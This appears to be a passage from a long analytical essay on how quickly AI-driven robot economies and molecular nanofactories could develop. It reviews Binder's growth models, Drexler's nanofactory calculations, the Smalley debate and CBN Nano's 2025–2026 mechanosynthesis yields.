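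In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, expect the physical economy to change in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers and the automated factories copy themselves about once a year, followed by nanotechnology in the third stage.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the most detailed calculation for the robot stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder explains that factories can't multiply quickly now because they need workers, who can't be manufactured. So people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. AI that could do all human cognitive work could also control robots, which factories can make. If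 a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks.

Binder starts from the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs, how fast it wears out, and the robots and computers that would replace its workers. In *The AI industrial explosion*, a series of posts, he uses a technique from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. He assumes no new technology, and in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* he also keeps today's production methods.

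*The AI industrial explosion part 3* lets production methods change, but only to ones already in use or used in the past, and growth speeds up. Modern factories use expensive machinery to save on wages. With cheap robot labour, an old-fashioned steel mill with fifty workers and less machinery could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers. Equipment wouldn't need to last for decades, because in an economy that doubles every year, a 30-year-old machine would be a negligible part of the total.

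| Economy | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world economy | about 15 years | Overcoming Bias |
| Fully automated, 2017 US methods | about 1 year | Binder |
| The same, with half of output reinvested | 20 months | Binder |
| The same, without fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 | Binder |
| Fully automated, best existing or past methods | 4 to 8 months | *The AI industrial explosion part 3* |
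| Molecular machines | days or weeks | *The industrial explosion* |

Construction delays matter more as machines become more productive. Suppose each unit of machinery makes new machinery at a rate of *a* units a year, and new machinery takes *τ* years to install. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *a*e^(−*gτ*). If *a* is 1, a half-year delay stretches the doubling time from about 8 months to about 12. If the machinery is ten times as productive, the same delay stretches the doubling time from 25 days to just over three months. Some delays are hard to shorten, because concrete has to set and a new chip factory needs a period of adjustment before most of its chips work. Kelly's point about calendar time therefore applies to factories as well as laboratories.

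Output also might not double in the first year, even with a doubling time of a year, because there are few autonomous robots now and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects the economy's total production to take several years to double. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

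Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* doubted that manufacturers could double their output of the most advanced chips every year, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so extra spending on chip factories could make up for the delays, but he said he hadn't studied the chip industry in detail. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. This is fair, because Binder assumes full automation from the start and doesn't estimate its probability.

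The case for the last stage is less detailed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living things already copy themselves in days or weeks, so machines might too. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 3* argued that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller, and estimated that a miniature economy would double in about five weeks. By that reasoning, molecular machines would be much faster still. Experience should also help. Solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper since 1976 while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a price cut of about 27 percent for each doubling of capacity. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, where atomically precise manufacturing is again the final phase.

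None of this shows how long it would take to get from robots to assemblers. But if the robot stage goes as Binder expects, an AI wouldn't need assemblers to change the world quickly. Once the automated economy is running, its output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years if it doubled every year.

### Questions that would decide between them

Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently smart mind to get molecular machines almost directly. Kelly, Hanson and Amodei expect such a mind to have to wait for experiments or for the rest of the economy, though Amodei expects a fairly short wait. The Forethought researchers expect robot factories to transform the economy first. Evidence on five questions would help decide who is right.

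1. **How many failed prototypes does a much better designer need?** The protein scenario needs the number to be close to zero, while Amodei expects some minimum that no amount of intelligence removes. Researchers can count how many rounds of testing AI-designed molecules and devices go through before they work. If the count keeps falling towards one as AI improves, that favours Yudkowsky. If it levels off at five or ten, even for the best systems, that favours Amodei.

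2. **How long does each round take?** Ten rounds of a week each take ten weeks, but ten rounds of a year each take a decade. Automated laboratories will show how much of today's waiting comes from people and paperwork, and how much from chemistry. It also matters how many rounds can run at once, because a mind that can test a thousand designs together may need fewer rounds.

3. **Can anyone make the first molecular tools with equipment that is already on sale?** If a small team built a programmable device out of purchased DNA and proteins, and the device could make parts from a stronger material, Hanson's argument would lose much of its force for nanotechnology. Repeated failures for lack of instruments that only a larger industry could supply would support him and the staged view.

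4. **How much of its own supply chain can an automated factory take over?** The useful measure is the value of the parts a factory still has to buy for each new factory it builds. Advanced chips are the obvious test, since a robot economy that had to wait for them would grow only as fast as the chip industry.

5. **Does production double in about a year once labour is no longer scarce?** Economists could check Binder's estimate in the first industries to replace nearly all their workers, by measuring how quickly new factories start up and whether extra spending shortens the wait for equipment. If capable robots were cheap and plentiful but output still took a decade to double, the Forethought timetable would be wrong. Yearly doublings before anyone had built an assembler would be strong evidence for the order of events that Davidson and Hadshar expect.

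## Whether molecular factories are physically possible

Drexler's factory would have dry, stiff parts made of diamond-like carbon. Nothing in nature works this way, so the case for it rests on calculation. Drexler did many of the calculations for his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and expanded them into *Nanosystems* the following year.

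### From feedstock to finished product

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of designs for machines that copy themselves, summarizes the proposed factory. The factory would use small organic molecules in solution to make an object of about a kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour.

Machinery in the wall first sorts the molecules. Drexler's sorter is a wheel with pockets around its rim, each shaped to hold the wanted molecule and few others. The turning wheel carries a molecule through the wall, where a rod pushes it out. Impurities sometimes get through, so several wheels work in series. If each wheel let through one impurity in a thousand, five in a row would let through one in 10¹⁵.

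Next, the factory attaches each molecule to a handle and turns the molecule into a reactive fragment, for example one with a carbon atom that lacks a bonding partner. Such a fragment bonds to almost anything it touches, so in a beaker it would form unwanted products. In the factory, it touches nothing else until a machine presses it against the workpiece.

Mills make the parts that the factory uses in large numbers. One belt carries the reactive fragments, another carries the workpieces, and rollers press the two together at the same angle every time. Each mill repeats a single reaction and needs no instructions. Programmable arms make the less common parts. Each arm is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and Freitas and Merkle count about 4 million atoms in its 49 parts, excluding the base. A loaded tool travels up a channel inside the arm and locks into place at the tip. The arm leans over,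 presses the tool against the chosen spot, leaves a few atoms there and swaps the used tool for a fresh one.

Chris Phoenix, a proponent of molecular manufacturing, points out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that one arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of material. Drexler's solution, convergent assembly, is to run enormous numbers of small machines and join their products in stages. In his ten-stage design, mills make blocks up to a micron wide, arms join these into larger blocks, and larger arms join those. The larger machines move more slowly, but they keep up because a block twice as wide contains eight times as much material, so a kilogram takes an eighth as many moves. Freitas and Merkle analyse a simpler scheme in which each stage joins eight blocks into one of twice the width. Thirty stages would then take the blocks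 from a nanometre to about a metre wide, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

### Speed, errors, heat and output

Drexler, in *Nanosystems*, used a different kind of calculation for each of the main figures. He had no working device to measure.

| Quantity | Drexler's figure | Kind of calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of placement | about 0.1 nanometres | Statistical mechanics of springs and rods that heat keeps shaking |
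| Speed of one arm | over a million operations a second | Scaling laws for small machines, and transition state theory, which estimates reaction rates from energy barriers |
| Errors | 1 in 10¹⁵ operations | The stiffness of the arm, and a model of the wrong sites within its reach |
| Heat | 1.1 kilowatts | A sum of estimated losses, including vibrations that moving parts set off |
| Output | 1 kilogram an hour | The sizes, speeds and delays of all the stages together |

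The arm is so small that it would not have to move fast to make a million placements a second. Swinging 100 nanometres and back in a microsecond takes an average speed of 20 centimetres a second, which is slower than walking. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reaches the same figure by comparison with atomic force microscopes, which feel a surface with a vibrating probe. The fastest probes vibrate hundreds of millions of times a second, so if each placement takes about a hundred vibrations, a million placements a second is reasonable.

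At that speed, the output is at least arithmetically possible. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so the factory has to place about 1.4 × 10²² atoms a second. If arms did all the work one atom at a time, the factory would need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. Freitas and Merkle estimate about 10 million atoms for each arm with its supports, so the arms would weigh only about two grams. That leaves nearly all of a one-kilogram factory for sorting, power, cooling and the later stages.

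The heat estimate leaves less margin for error. At 1.1 kilowatts for an hour, the factory gives off about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each atom in the product, roughly a seventh of the energy of one carbon–carbon bond. The machinery therefore has to waste very little of the energy involved in making and breaking bonds. Removing this much heat would be easy. Drexler designed a coolant of tiny encapsulated ice particles in liquid pentane, which absorbs 120 million joules per cubic metre as the ice melts, so a flow of nine millilitres a second would cool the whole factory.

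Rintamaki accepts Drexler's claims about precision and speed but leaves the output of a kilogram an hour "in a state of limbo", because nobody has come close to building anything by convergent assembly. The output figure also depends on Drexler having found nearly all the ways such machinery loses energy to friction. His precision figure is easier to check.

### How much an arm would shake

Every object at room temperature vibrates, and at the scale of atoms the vibration matters. An arm that bends under load behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, the force needed to push the tip sideways by a given distance. Pushing it a distance *x* stores an energy of ½*kx*². Statistical mechanics gives this kind of motion an average thermal energy of ½*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. Setting the two equal gives the typical error in the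 tip's position, as a root-mean-square average:

*x*<sub>rms</sub> = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*)

At 300 kelvin, *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A solid diamond rod with the arm's dimensions would have a stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre, from the standard formula for a beam held at one end. The real arm is hollow and has joints, so 25 newtons per metre is a safer value. The 0.154-nanometre bond between two carbon atoms in diamond gives a length scale for comparison.

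| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical error (nanometres) | Share of a bond length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 132% |
| 1 | 0.064 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.013 | 8% |
| 120 | 0.006 | 4% |

A floppy arm would therefore miss by more than the length of a chemical bond, while a stiff one would typically miss by less than a tenth of that length. This is why Drexler designed thick, stubby arms. A rod's stiffness rises with the fourth power of its width, so an arm half as wide would be one-sixteenth as stiff and would shake four times as much.

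Even when the typical error is 8 percent, much larger errors occasionally occur. Thermal errors follow a bell curve, so the chance of an error more than eight times the typical size is about 1 in 10¹⁵, which is Drexler's error rate. For the 25-newton arm, eight times the typical error is 0.10 nanometres. If a fragment bonds to whichever site is nearer, the closest wrong site must be at least 0.2 nanometres away to achieve that rate. On the face along which diamond splits most easily, neighbouring atoms in the top layer are 0.25 nanometres apart, so the arm could achieve Drexler's error rate there.

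The error rate is also very sensitive to stiffness. With half the stiffness, the same wrong site would lie only 5.7 typical errors away, and the error rate would rise about ten-millionfold, to roughly 1 in 10⁸. That might still be low enough for a first machine. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler's minimal assembler, which has about 20 million atoms, could tolerate an error rate of 1 in 10⁸. At that rate a copy would contain 0.2 mistakes on average, and about four copies in five would be perfect. A mature factory needs the lower rate of 1 in 10¹⁵, because a single one-micron block of diamond contains some 180 billion atoms. At that rate about one block in 6,000 would have an atom out of place, while at 1 in 10⁸ every block would have well over a thousand.

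Thermal noise therefore doesn't rule the factory out, provided its parts are as stiff as diamond. But the formula only gives the position of the tip. Drexler and Richard Smalley argued about whether the right reaction would happen once the tip got there.

### The dispute with Smalley

Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of buckminsterfullerene, a hollow ball of sixty carbon atoms. In September 2001 he published *Of Chemistry, Love, and Nanobots* in *Scientific American*. He argued that an atom in a chemical reaction responds to all the atoms around it, perhaps five to fifteen of them, and that a machine would have to control every one. This would require many manipulators, which are themselves made of atoms and so wouldn't all fit in a space a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that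 an atom would often bond to the manipulator and fail to come off in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental and concluded that self-copying mechanical nanobots were impossible.

Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and five colleagues replied the same year. They wrote that many reactions involve only two partners, and that a surface can hold one still while a single tip carries the other. They agreed that some atoms would stick to some tools, but argued that a designer needs only reactions in which the workpiece binds the fragment more strongly than the tool does. Their best argument was that if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems, ribosomes couldn't build proteins.

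They also objected to Smalley's assumption that each assembler would handle a billion atoms a second, a thousand times Drexler's figure. They said diamond-like machinery running at that speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

Drexler wrote Smalley two open letters in 2003, and in December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he thought a machine that relied on enzymes would have to work in water, and so could make only the materials of living things. He pointed out that biology can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. He asked Drexler what chemistry would do the same job without water.

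Drexler answered that his factory would use neither enzymes nor solvents. Its machinery would hold reactive molecules apart until they were in position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that simply pushing two molecular objects together can't make them react as desired, and he expected most such attempts to give the wrong product.

Smalley was wrong to claim that molecular factories are impossible. The ribosome is a counterexample to the general claim, and researchers have moved single atoms with microscope tips since 1990. Ray Kurzweil and Rintamaki both judged that Drexler won the debate, and Kurzweil also cited experiments in which enzymes work without water.

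But Smalley's question about the chemistry was a good one, and Drexler didn't answer it in the exchange. Ribosomes make only proteins, and they do it in water. Drexler needs a set of dry reactions that can build every part of the factory, including the tools that carry out the reactions. *Nanosystems* analyses candidate reactions and several ways to build up diamond in some detail, but it doesn't follow them through to a complete machine, so both sides could go on claiming to be right. Steven Edwards complained in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that readers learn the manipulator has 4 million atoms, but not which atoms or how anyone would put them together.

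### Surfaces, friction, dirt and the missing route

Two physicists raised objections that are harder to answer because they concern the design itself. Richard Jones, the author of *Soft Machines* (2004), thinks the machinery of cells works so well because it exploits the constant jostling of molecules in water, whereas Drexler's would have to resist it. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who manipulates atoms with probe microscopes, debated the design with Phoenix in a long exchange of letters. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with some of the criticisms in Jones's book, including those about positional errors. The calculation above suggests this is fair for the shaking of the arm, but Jones had other objections too.

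One objection is that the atoms may not stay where the designer puts them. An atom inside diamond has four neighbours, but an atom on a bare surface has fewer, so surface atoms often shift and form new bonds with one another. On one common face of silicon, they rearrange into a complicated pattern that repeats only every seven atoms in each direction. Small parts have a large share of their atoms near the surface. In a cube of diamond three nanometres wide, more than a quarter of the atoms lie within a bond length of the outside. For much of his design work, Drexler used molecular mechanics, which treats atoms as balls joined by springs. The designer chooses which atoms the springs connect, so the model can't show that the atoms would bond differently. Moriarty added that every half-built part has exposed bonds, and that real probe tips change shape in use.

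The usual reply is to cap the surface with hydrogen, which gives each exposed carbon atom a partner, and to uncover only the few sites where the next atoms will go. A part also doesn't have to be the most stable arrangement of its atoms. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier to change. Atoms in a solid vibrate about 10¹³ times a second, and according to transition state theory, a site with a barrier of height *E* rearranges about 10¹³ × e^(−*E*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*) times a second. With a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts, less than half the strength of a carbon–carbon bond, a given site would last about 50,000 years at room temperature. An arm with 10 million such sites would have one rearrange about every two days. With barriers of 2 electronvolts, this would happen less than once in a million years.

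The question Jones raises is therefore whether the barriers are high enough in each finished part and at each step of its construction. Chemists can calculate this for small pieces. The 2008 theoretical study *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* did so for a set of tools meant to build diamond and concluded that they should work. According to Rintamaki, nobody has published a direct experimental follow-up.

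Friction casts more doubt on the factory's projected performance than on whether it could work at all. Nearly all its machinery consists of surfaces that slide or roll past each other, and some of the energy is lost as vibration. Rintamaki reports that researchers who studied mechanical computers of Drexler's kind found more sources of friction than he had allowed for. Drexler neglects both friction and electrical resistance in his figure for electric motors, over 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre. A hundred cubic metres of such motors would handle as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Drexler means motors far smaller than a micron, so the comparison doesn't refute him, but it shows how much depends on small losses.

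One of Rintamaki's readers, Mark Friedenbach, argued that the problem with mechanical computers doesn't apply to gears and motors. Rintamaki replied that nobody understands friction between such parts well enough to be sure. Designers could try to use superlubricity, an effect in which some surfaces whose atoms don't line up slide over each other with almost no resistance. They could also run the machines more slowly, because when drag is proportional to speed, the power lost falls with the square of the speed. If the true losses were ten times Drexler's estimate, the factory could get back to 1.1 kilowatts by running about three times slower, and would then take a little over three hours to make a kilogram.

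Contamination is another problem. Reactive fragments would bind to any stray molecule of water or oxygen, so the workspace has to stay clean while feedstock comes in and products go out. Jones called this the feed-through problem. The minimal assembler, a box about 100 nanometres wide, would have to contain no stray gas molecules at all. Even one would amount to a pressure of about 4 pascals, several hundred million times higher than the pressures laboratory vacuum chambers routinely reach.

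But the small volume also helps, because one reactive patch on the wall can clear the box by catching that one molecule. The sorting wheels could in principle make impurities in the feedstock very rare. If one molecule in 10¹⁵ were an impurity, an arm that handled a million molecules a second would meet one about every thirty years. Nobody has tested whether real sorting wheels would be that selective.

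The last objection is the most important for Yudkowsky's claim. Jones and Moriarty saw no convincing way to build the first factory, even if a finished one would work. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, had proposed that people start by learning to design proteins and use them as parts of machines that position reactive molecules. *Nanosystems* ends with a longer plan, worked out backwards from the finished factory. Molecular blocks first assemble themselves in liquid. Simple machines made from these blocks then do positional chemistry, still in liquid. Later machines with a sealed, inert interior make diamond-like parts.

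The order is sensible, but there is no detailed design for the step from the liquid to the sealed interior. Natural proteins mostly depend on water to fold and hold their shape, so skill at designing proteins may not help much with machines that have to keep water out. The alternative is to skip proteins and build stiff structures directly with probe microscopes in a vacuum. Rintamaki lists five milestones on this path: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. He counts only the first as done. He also considers the 4-million-atom arm a poor choice for a first assembler and would look for something smaller.

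Phoenix, a supporter, conceded that earlier theory had given "only incomplete and fragmentary answers" about how to use such devices in practice. In 2008 a British research council granted £1.5 million over six years for experiments on mechanosynthesis, and Moriarty, who had raised objections, set out to test whether Drexler's supporters were right.

### The 2006 review and later assessments

The US National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. Its committee reviewed the technical content of *Nanosystems* and found no physical law that the proposal broke. It accepted that people can calculate how such systems might perform, but concluded that the best research path and the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that engineers could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted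 at this time". The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations to connect the theory with real devices.

The committee rejected Smalley's certainty but gave Drexler little of what he wanted. In effect, it doubted that his easily analysed designs and large safety margins made his minimum figures reliable. Drexler and the committee could both be partly right, because the margins protect against errors in the quantities he calculated, such as stiffness, but not against a process he left out.

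The theory has changed little since then. Rintamaki's 2024 review is the most detailed recent check of the book, though he had worked through only the first few chapters closely. He concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, but he expects the machines to be slower and weaker than Drexler calculated. His main objection to the method is that Drexler often treats parts only a few dozen atoms wide as smooth, continuous material. He would model such parts atom by atom, even though that takes far more computing. Like Yudkowsky, he also doubts the assumption that broken parts fail immediately and visibly. Drexler assumed this because atoms vibrate so fast that a misplaced one usually causes trouble at once. But Rintamaki thinks that slow, hidden failures become more likely as the machines get larger, and that a factory would need sensors and spare parts to cope with them.

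In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), Shvydun, Bristot and Sato surveyed what people build with atomic precision today, such as folded DNA and small electronic parts, but didn't recalculate Drexler's figures. They found a collection of separate specialities in an early stage. They consider scaling up a huge barrier because each step from the microscopic to the visible adds more places where something can fail.

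These problems could greatly reduce the factory's output without making it useless. At a thousandth of Drexler's output, it would still make its own weight in products in about six weeks. The lack of progress since 1992 is weaker evidence against the factory than it looks, because few people have tried to develop one. According to Rintamaki, almost all American nanotechnology funding went to the small-scale chemistry that Smalley favoured, and for years other scientists derided Drexler's version as pseudoscience.

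## What laboratories can build atom by atom

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp probe about a nanometre from a surface and measures the current that leaks across the gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can map single atoms. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported using one to move 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell out the company's name.

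Xenon barely bonds to anything, so pushing its atoms around involved little chemistry. A molecular factory has to make and break covalent bonds, which are strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan did this with an atomic force microscope. They pressed its tip gently onto a chosen atom in a silicon surface until the atom came out, and they also put a single atom back into a hole. They used only mechanical force, with no applied voltage.

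Repeating this reliably was hard because microscopists seldom know which atoms are at the probe's tip. They often prepare a probe by touching it to the surface, which leaves the atoms at its tip in a random arrangement. Makers of atomic-scale electronics avoid the problem by using electrons from the probe to knock hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. They then let in a gas whose molecules stick only to the bare spots. This method has produced transistors that depend on a single atom, but it works precisely for only a few elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic, and the gas molecules land in random orientations.

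The few researchers who wanted to build diamond by mechanosynthesis stopped publishing papers after 2011 and filed patents instead, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of them. In August 2025 they released a preprint from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by Canadian Bank Note, which prints currency and passports. OBJ's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reports that Canadian Bank Note bought the nanotechnology assets of a Californian firm, and that CBN Nano had about 70 staff when it won the $40 million in federal funding. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who defended Drexler against Smalley in 2001, have co-written some of its papers.

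### The inverted microscope

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided relying on an unknown tip by swapping the roles of probe and sample. Their probe is broad and flat, and molecules standing on the sample serve as the sharp points.

The probe starts as a silicon pyramid a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating it at 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts its point and leaves a clean, flat terrace of crystalline silicon, tens of nanometres across, to build on. Hydrogen then bonds to the terrace and makes it unreactive.

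Each molecule on the sample has a stiff cage of atoms arranged as in diamond, except germanium replaces one carbon. Three legs fix the cage to the sample. Two carbon atoms stand on top of the cage, capped by an iodine atom. When the probe passes over a molecule, current flows through it, and the resulting image shows the probe's atoms. The same molecule can react with the spot on the probe that it has just imaged. Moving to another molecule is like changing to a new tip, and the operator can return to an earlier molecule at any time.

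To remove one hydrogen atom from the terrace, the operator follows five steps:

1. Image the terrace through a molecule and choose a hydrogen atom.
2. Raise the voltage to around four volts until the iodine comes off. The carbon beneath it now lacks a bonding partner and is very reactive.
3. Line up the bare carbon with the chosen atom and set the voltage to zero.
4. Bring the two sides 0.2 nanometres closer, pull back and take another image. If nothing has changed, go 0.05 nanometres deeper and try again.
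5. Image the spot through an unused molecule to check the result.

In the example that Barrera and colleagues describe, the hydrogen came away on the fourth approach, at 0.35 nanometres.

Smalley had objected that simply pushing two molecular objects together can't make them react as desired. In this experiment it does, because the energy barrier depends on the distance between them. The hydrogen atom has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the carbon than on the silicon, but when the two sides are farther apart, it must cross a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to reach the carbon. By the transition state formula used earlier for surface atoms, crossing would take about five or six months at room temperature and would effectively never happen at the experiment's 4.4 kelvin. The barrier disappears as the two sides come together, so the reaction happens only where the operator closes the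 gap.

Barrera and colleagues removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts, but it was the intended one in only 20. They removed a second atom beside the first gap in all 24 attempts, and it was the intended one in 21. At these rates, both atoms would be the right ones about 62 percent of the time. In the one outright failure, the molecule apparently broke between approaches, so the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area.

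### Placing carbon

In May 2026 the company reported that it could add atoms as well as remove them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes work at 4 kelvin with the same molecule. Atoms on this silicon surface pair up in rows with troughs between them. The operator first uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a trough. A molecule without its iodine then approaches the two bare silicon atoms, and its outer carbon bonds to one of them. As the molecule retreats, the bond between its carbon pair and its germanium breaks. The pair stays behind and tips over to bond with the second silicon atom, bridging the trough.

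The team repeated this nine times to draw an X out of 18 carbon atoms. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks. The team also brought a second molecule up to a pair already on the surface and joined two more carbon atoms to it. This made a chain of four carbons across the trough, which nobody had reported before. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers.

| Transfer | Successes | Yield |
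|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| One pair extended to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| The other pair extended too | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four yields gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the whole eight-carbon pattern without a mistake, before counting errors in removing the hydrogen. The yield of the last step is the least certain, since its 32 attempts are compatible with a true yield anywhere from 68 to 93 percent. That step is also the most crowded, and it repeatedly produced the same faulty product. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the new carbon sometimes joins the neighbouring chain. If so, yields may fall further as structures get denser. In nine of the 24 failures across all four steps, the molecule took a hydrogen atom from nearby instead of depositing its carbon.

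The microscope doesn't identify elements directly, so these counts depend on how the company interprets its images. The evidence for the carbon pairs is good, because the images match simulations and change in a characteristic way when a molecule has lost its carbon. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C₂ on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, produced the same feature by a different chemical method, though they also work at the company. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is slightly weaker, because the simulation shows a detail that is missing from the real image. Cowie and colleagues attribute this to limited resolution.

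### One tool that sticks and one that doesn't

In June 2026 the company reported tests of the same molecule on silicon without any hydrogen (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*). The molecule left its carbon pair behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. When the carbon transferred, it could settle in any of three positions. The team could rarely aim for a particular structure that took more than about five steps.

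This is a laboratory measurement of Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. The bond that breaks first as the two sides separate determines where the atoms end up, and the competing bonds here are close in strength. Calculations put the germanium–carbon bond about 1 percent stronger than the competing silicon–carbon bond, which would favour the carbon staying on the tool, but the carbon usually transferred.

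The company has found two ways to deal with this. One is to prepare the site so that the carbon has only one good place to land. The same molecule that succeeded in 54 percent of attempts on bare silicon succeeded in 93 percent on a hydrogen-covered surface with two atoms missing.

The other way is to change the tool. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new molecule never left its carbon behind. It removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to cut an L-shaped hole about ten atoms in size. Drexler and his colleagues had told Smalley that a designer could choose reactions in which the atoms stick to the right side, and both kinds of transfer now have working examples.

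The result at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is encouraging for machines that would have to run warm. Thermal shaking grows with the square root of temperature, so parts at 77 kelvin shake about half as much as they would at room temperature. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of the carbon transfers so far, they would shake about an eighth as much as at room temperature.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a favourable commentary, argues that CBN has begun to settle the central question of the old debate, whether reactions can be reliably controlled by mechanical means without the water and enzymes of living things. That seems fair for the few reactions CBN has shown. Drexler's factory would need a full set, including ones that build diamond and ones that make new tools. CBN's chemists make the tool molecules by ordinary synthesis, and the structures built so far are patterns on silicon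 one or two carbon pairs deep. CBN has yet to achieve most of Rintamaki's second milestone, a three-dimensional structure.

### How far a 93 percent yield goes

If a product needs *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins it, the chance of a perfect product is *p*ⁿ, which falls exponentially as *n* grows.

| Success per step | 9 steps | 100 steps | 1 million steps |
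|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 52% | 0.07% | effectively zero |
| 99% | 91% | 37% | effectively zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | effectively zero |
| 99.99993% | almost 100% | 99.99% | 50% |

At a 93 percent success rate per step, all nine carbon pairs of the X would succeed on the first try about half the time, and a hundred steps would almost never all succeed. An even chance of completing a million steps without an error requires an error rate of (ln 2)/1,000,000, or about 7 in 10 million. That is a hundred thousand times lower than 7 percent, and *Nanosystems* assumes a far lower rate, 1 in 10¹⁵. Drexler's manipulator arm, which has 4 million atoms, would take 2 million steps at two atoms per step.

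The redesigned tool succeeded in all 100 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show directly that the rate was below 7 in 10 million, the company would need more than 4 million attempts without a failure.

With perfect error correction, the operator would notice every mistake, undo it and try again. A million correct steps at a 93 percent success rate would then take about 1,075,000 attempts, so the errors would add only a little time. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps with no uncorrected mistake, the operator could miss or fail to fix only one mistake in every 100,000.

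The inverted microscope makes mistakes easy to notice, because the operator images the site after every approach. Methods for repairing them are less developed. Blue and colleagues once knocked loose an extra silicon atom and then picked it up with another tool, which they call "a preliminary form of error correction". Barrera and colleagues can also shift a gap in the hydrogen layer from one atom to its neighbour. Both repairs involve silicon and hydrogen, but someone building with carbon would also have to remove misplaced carbon pairs from the surface. An accident like the one that stripped a large area of hydrogen could destroy a half-finished object.

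A builder could instead make small pieces, throw away the bad ones and join the good ones. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, about 48 percent of ten-step pieces would come out right, so discarding the rest would only about double the work. Drexler's convergent assembly likewise joins small blocks into larger ones. But joining pieces requires a way to pick up a finished piece and attach it elsewhere, and every join could fail too.

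### How long a step takes

The company's preprints report yields but not speeds, so the time per step has to be estimated from the procedure. In the hydrogen example, the operator takes one image at the start, one after the iodine comes off, one after each of four approaches and one through a fresh molecule. Assuming each image takes a minute, the step takes at least seven minutes. A million such steps would take about 13 years of continuous work, whereas Drexler's arm is supposed to do them in a second.

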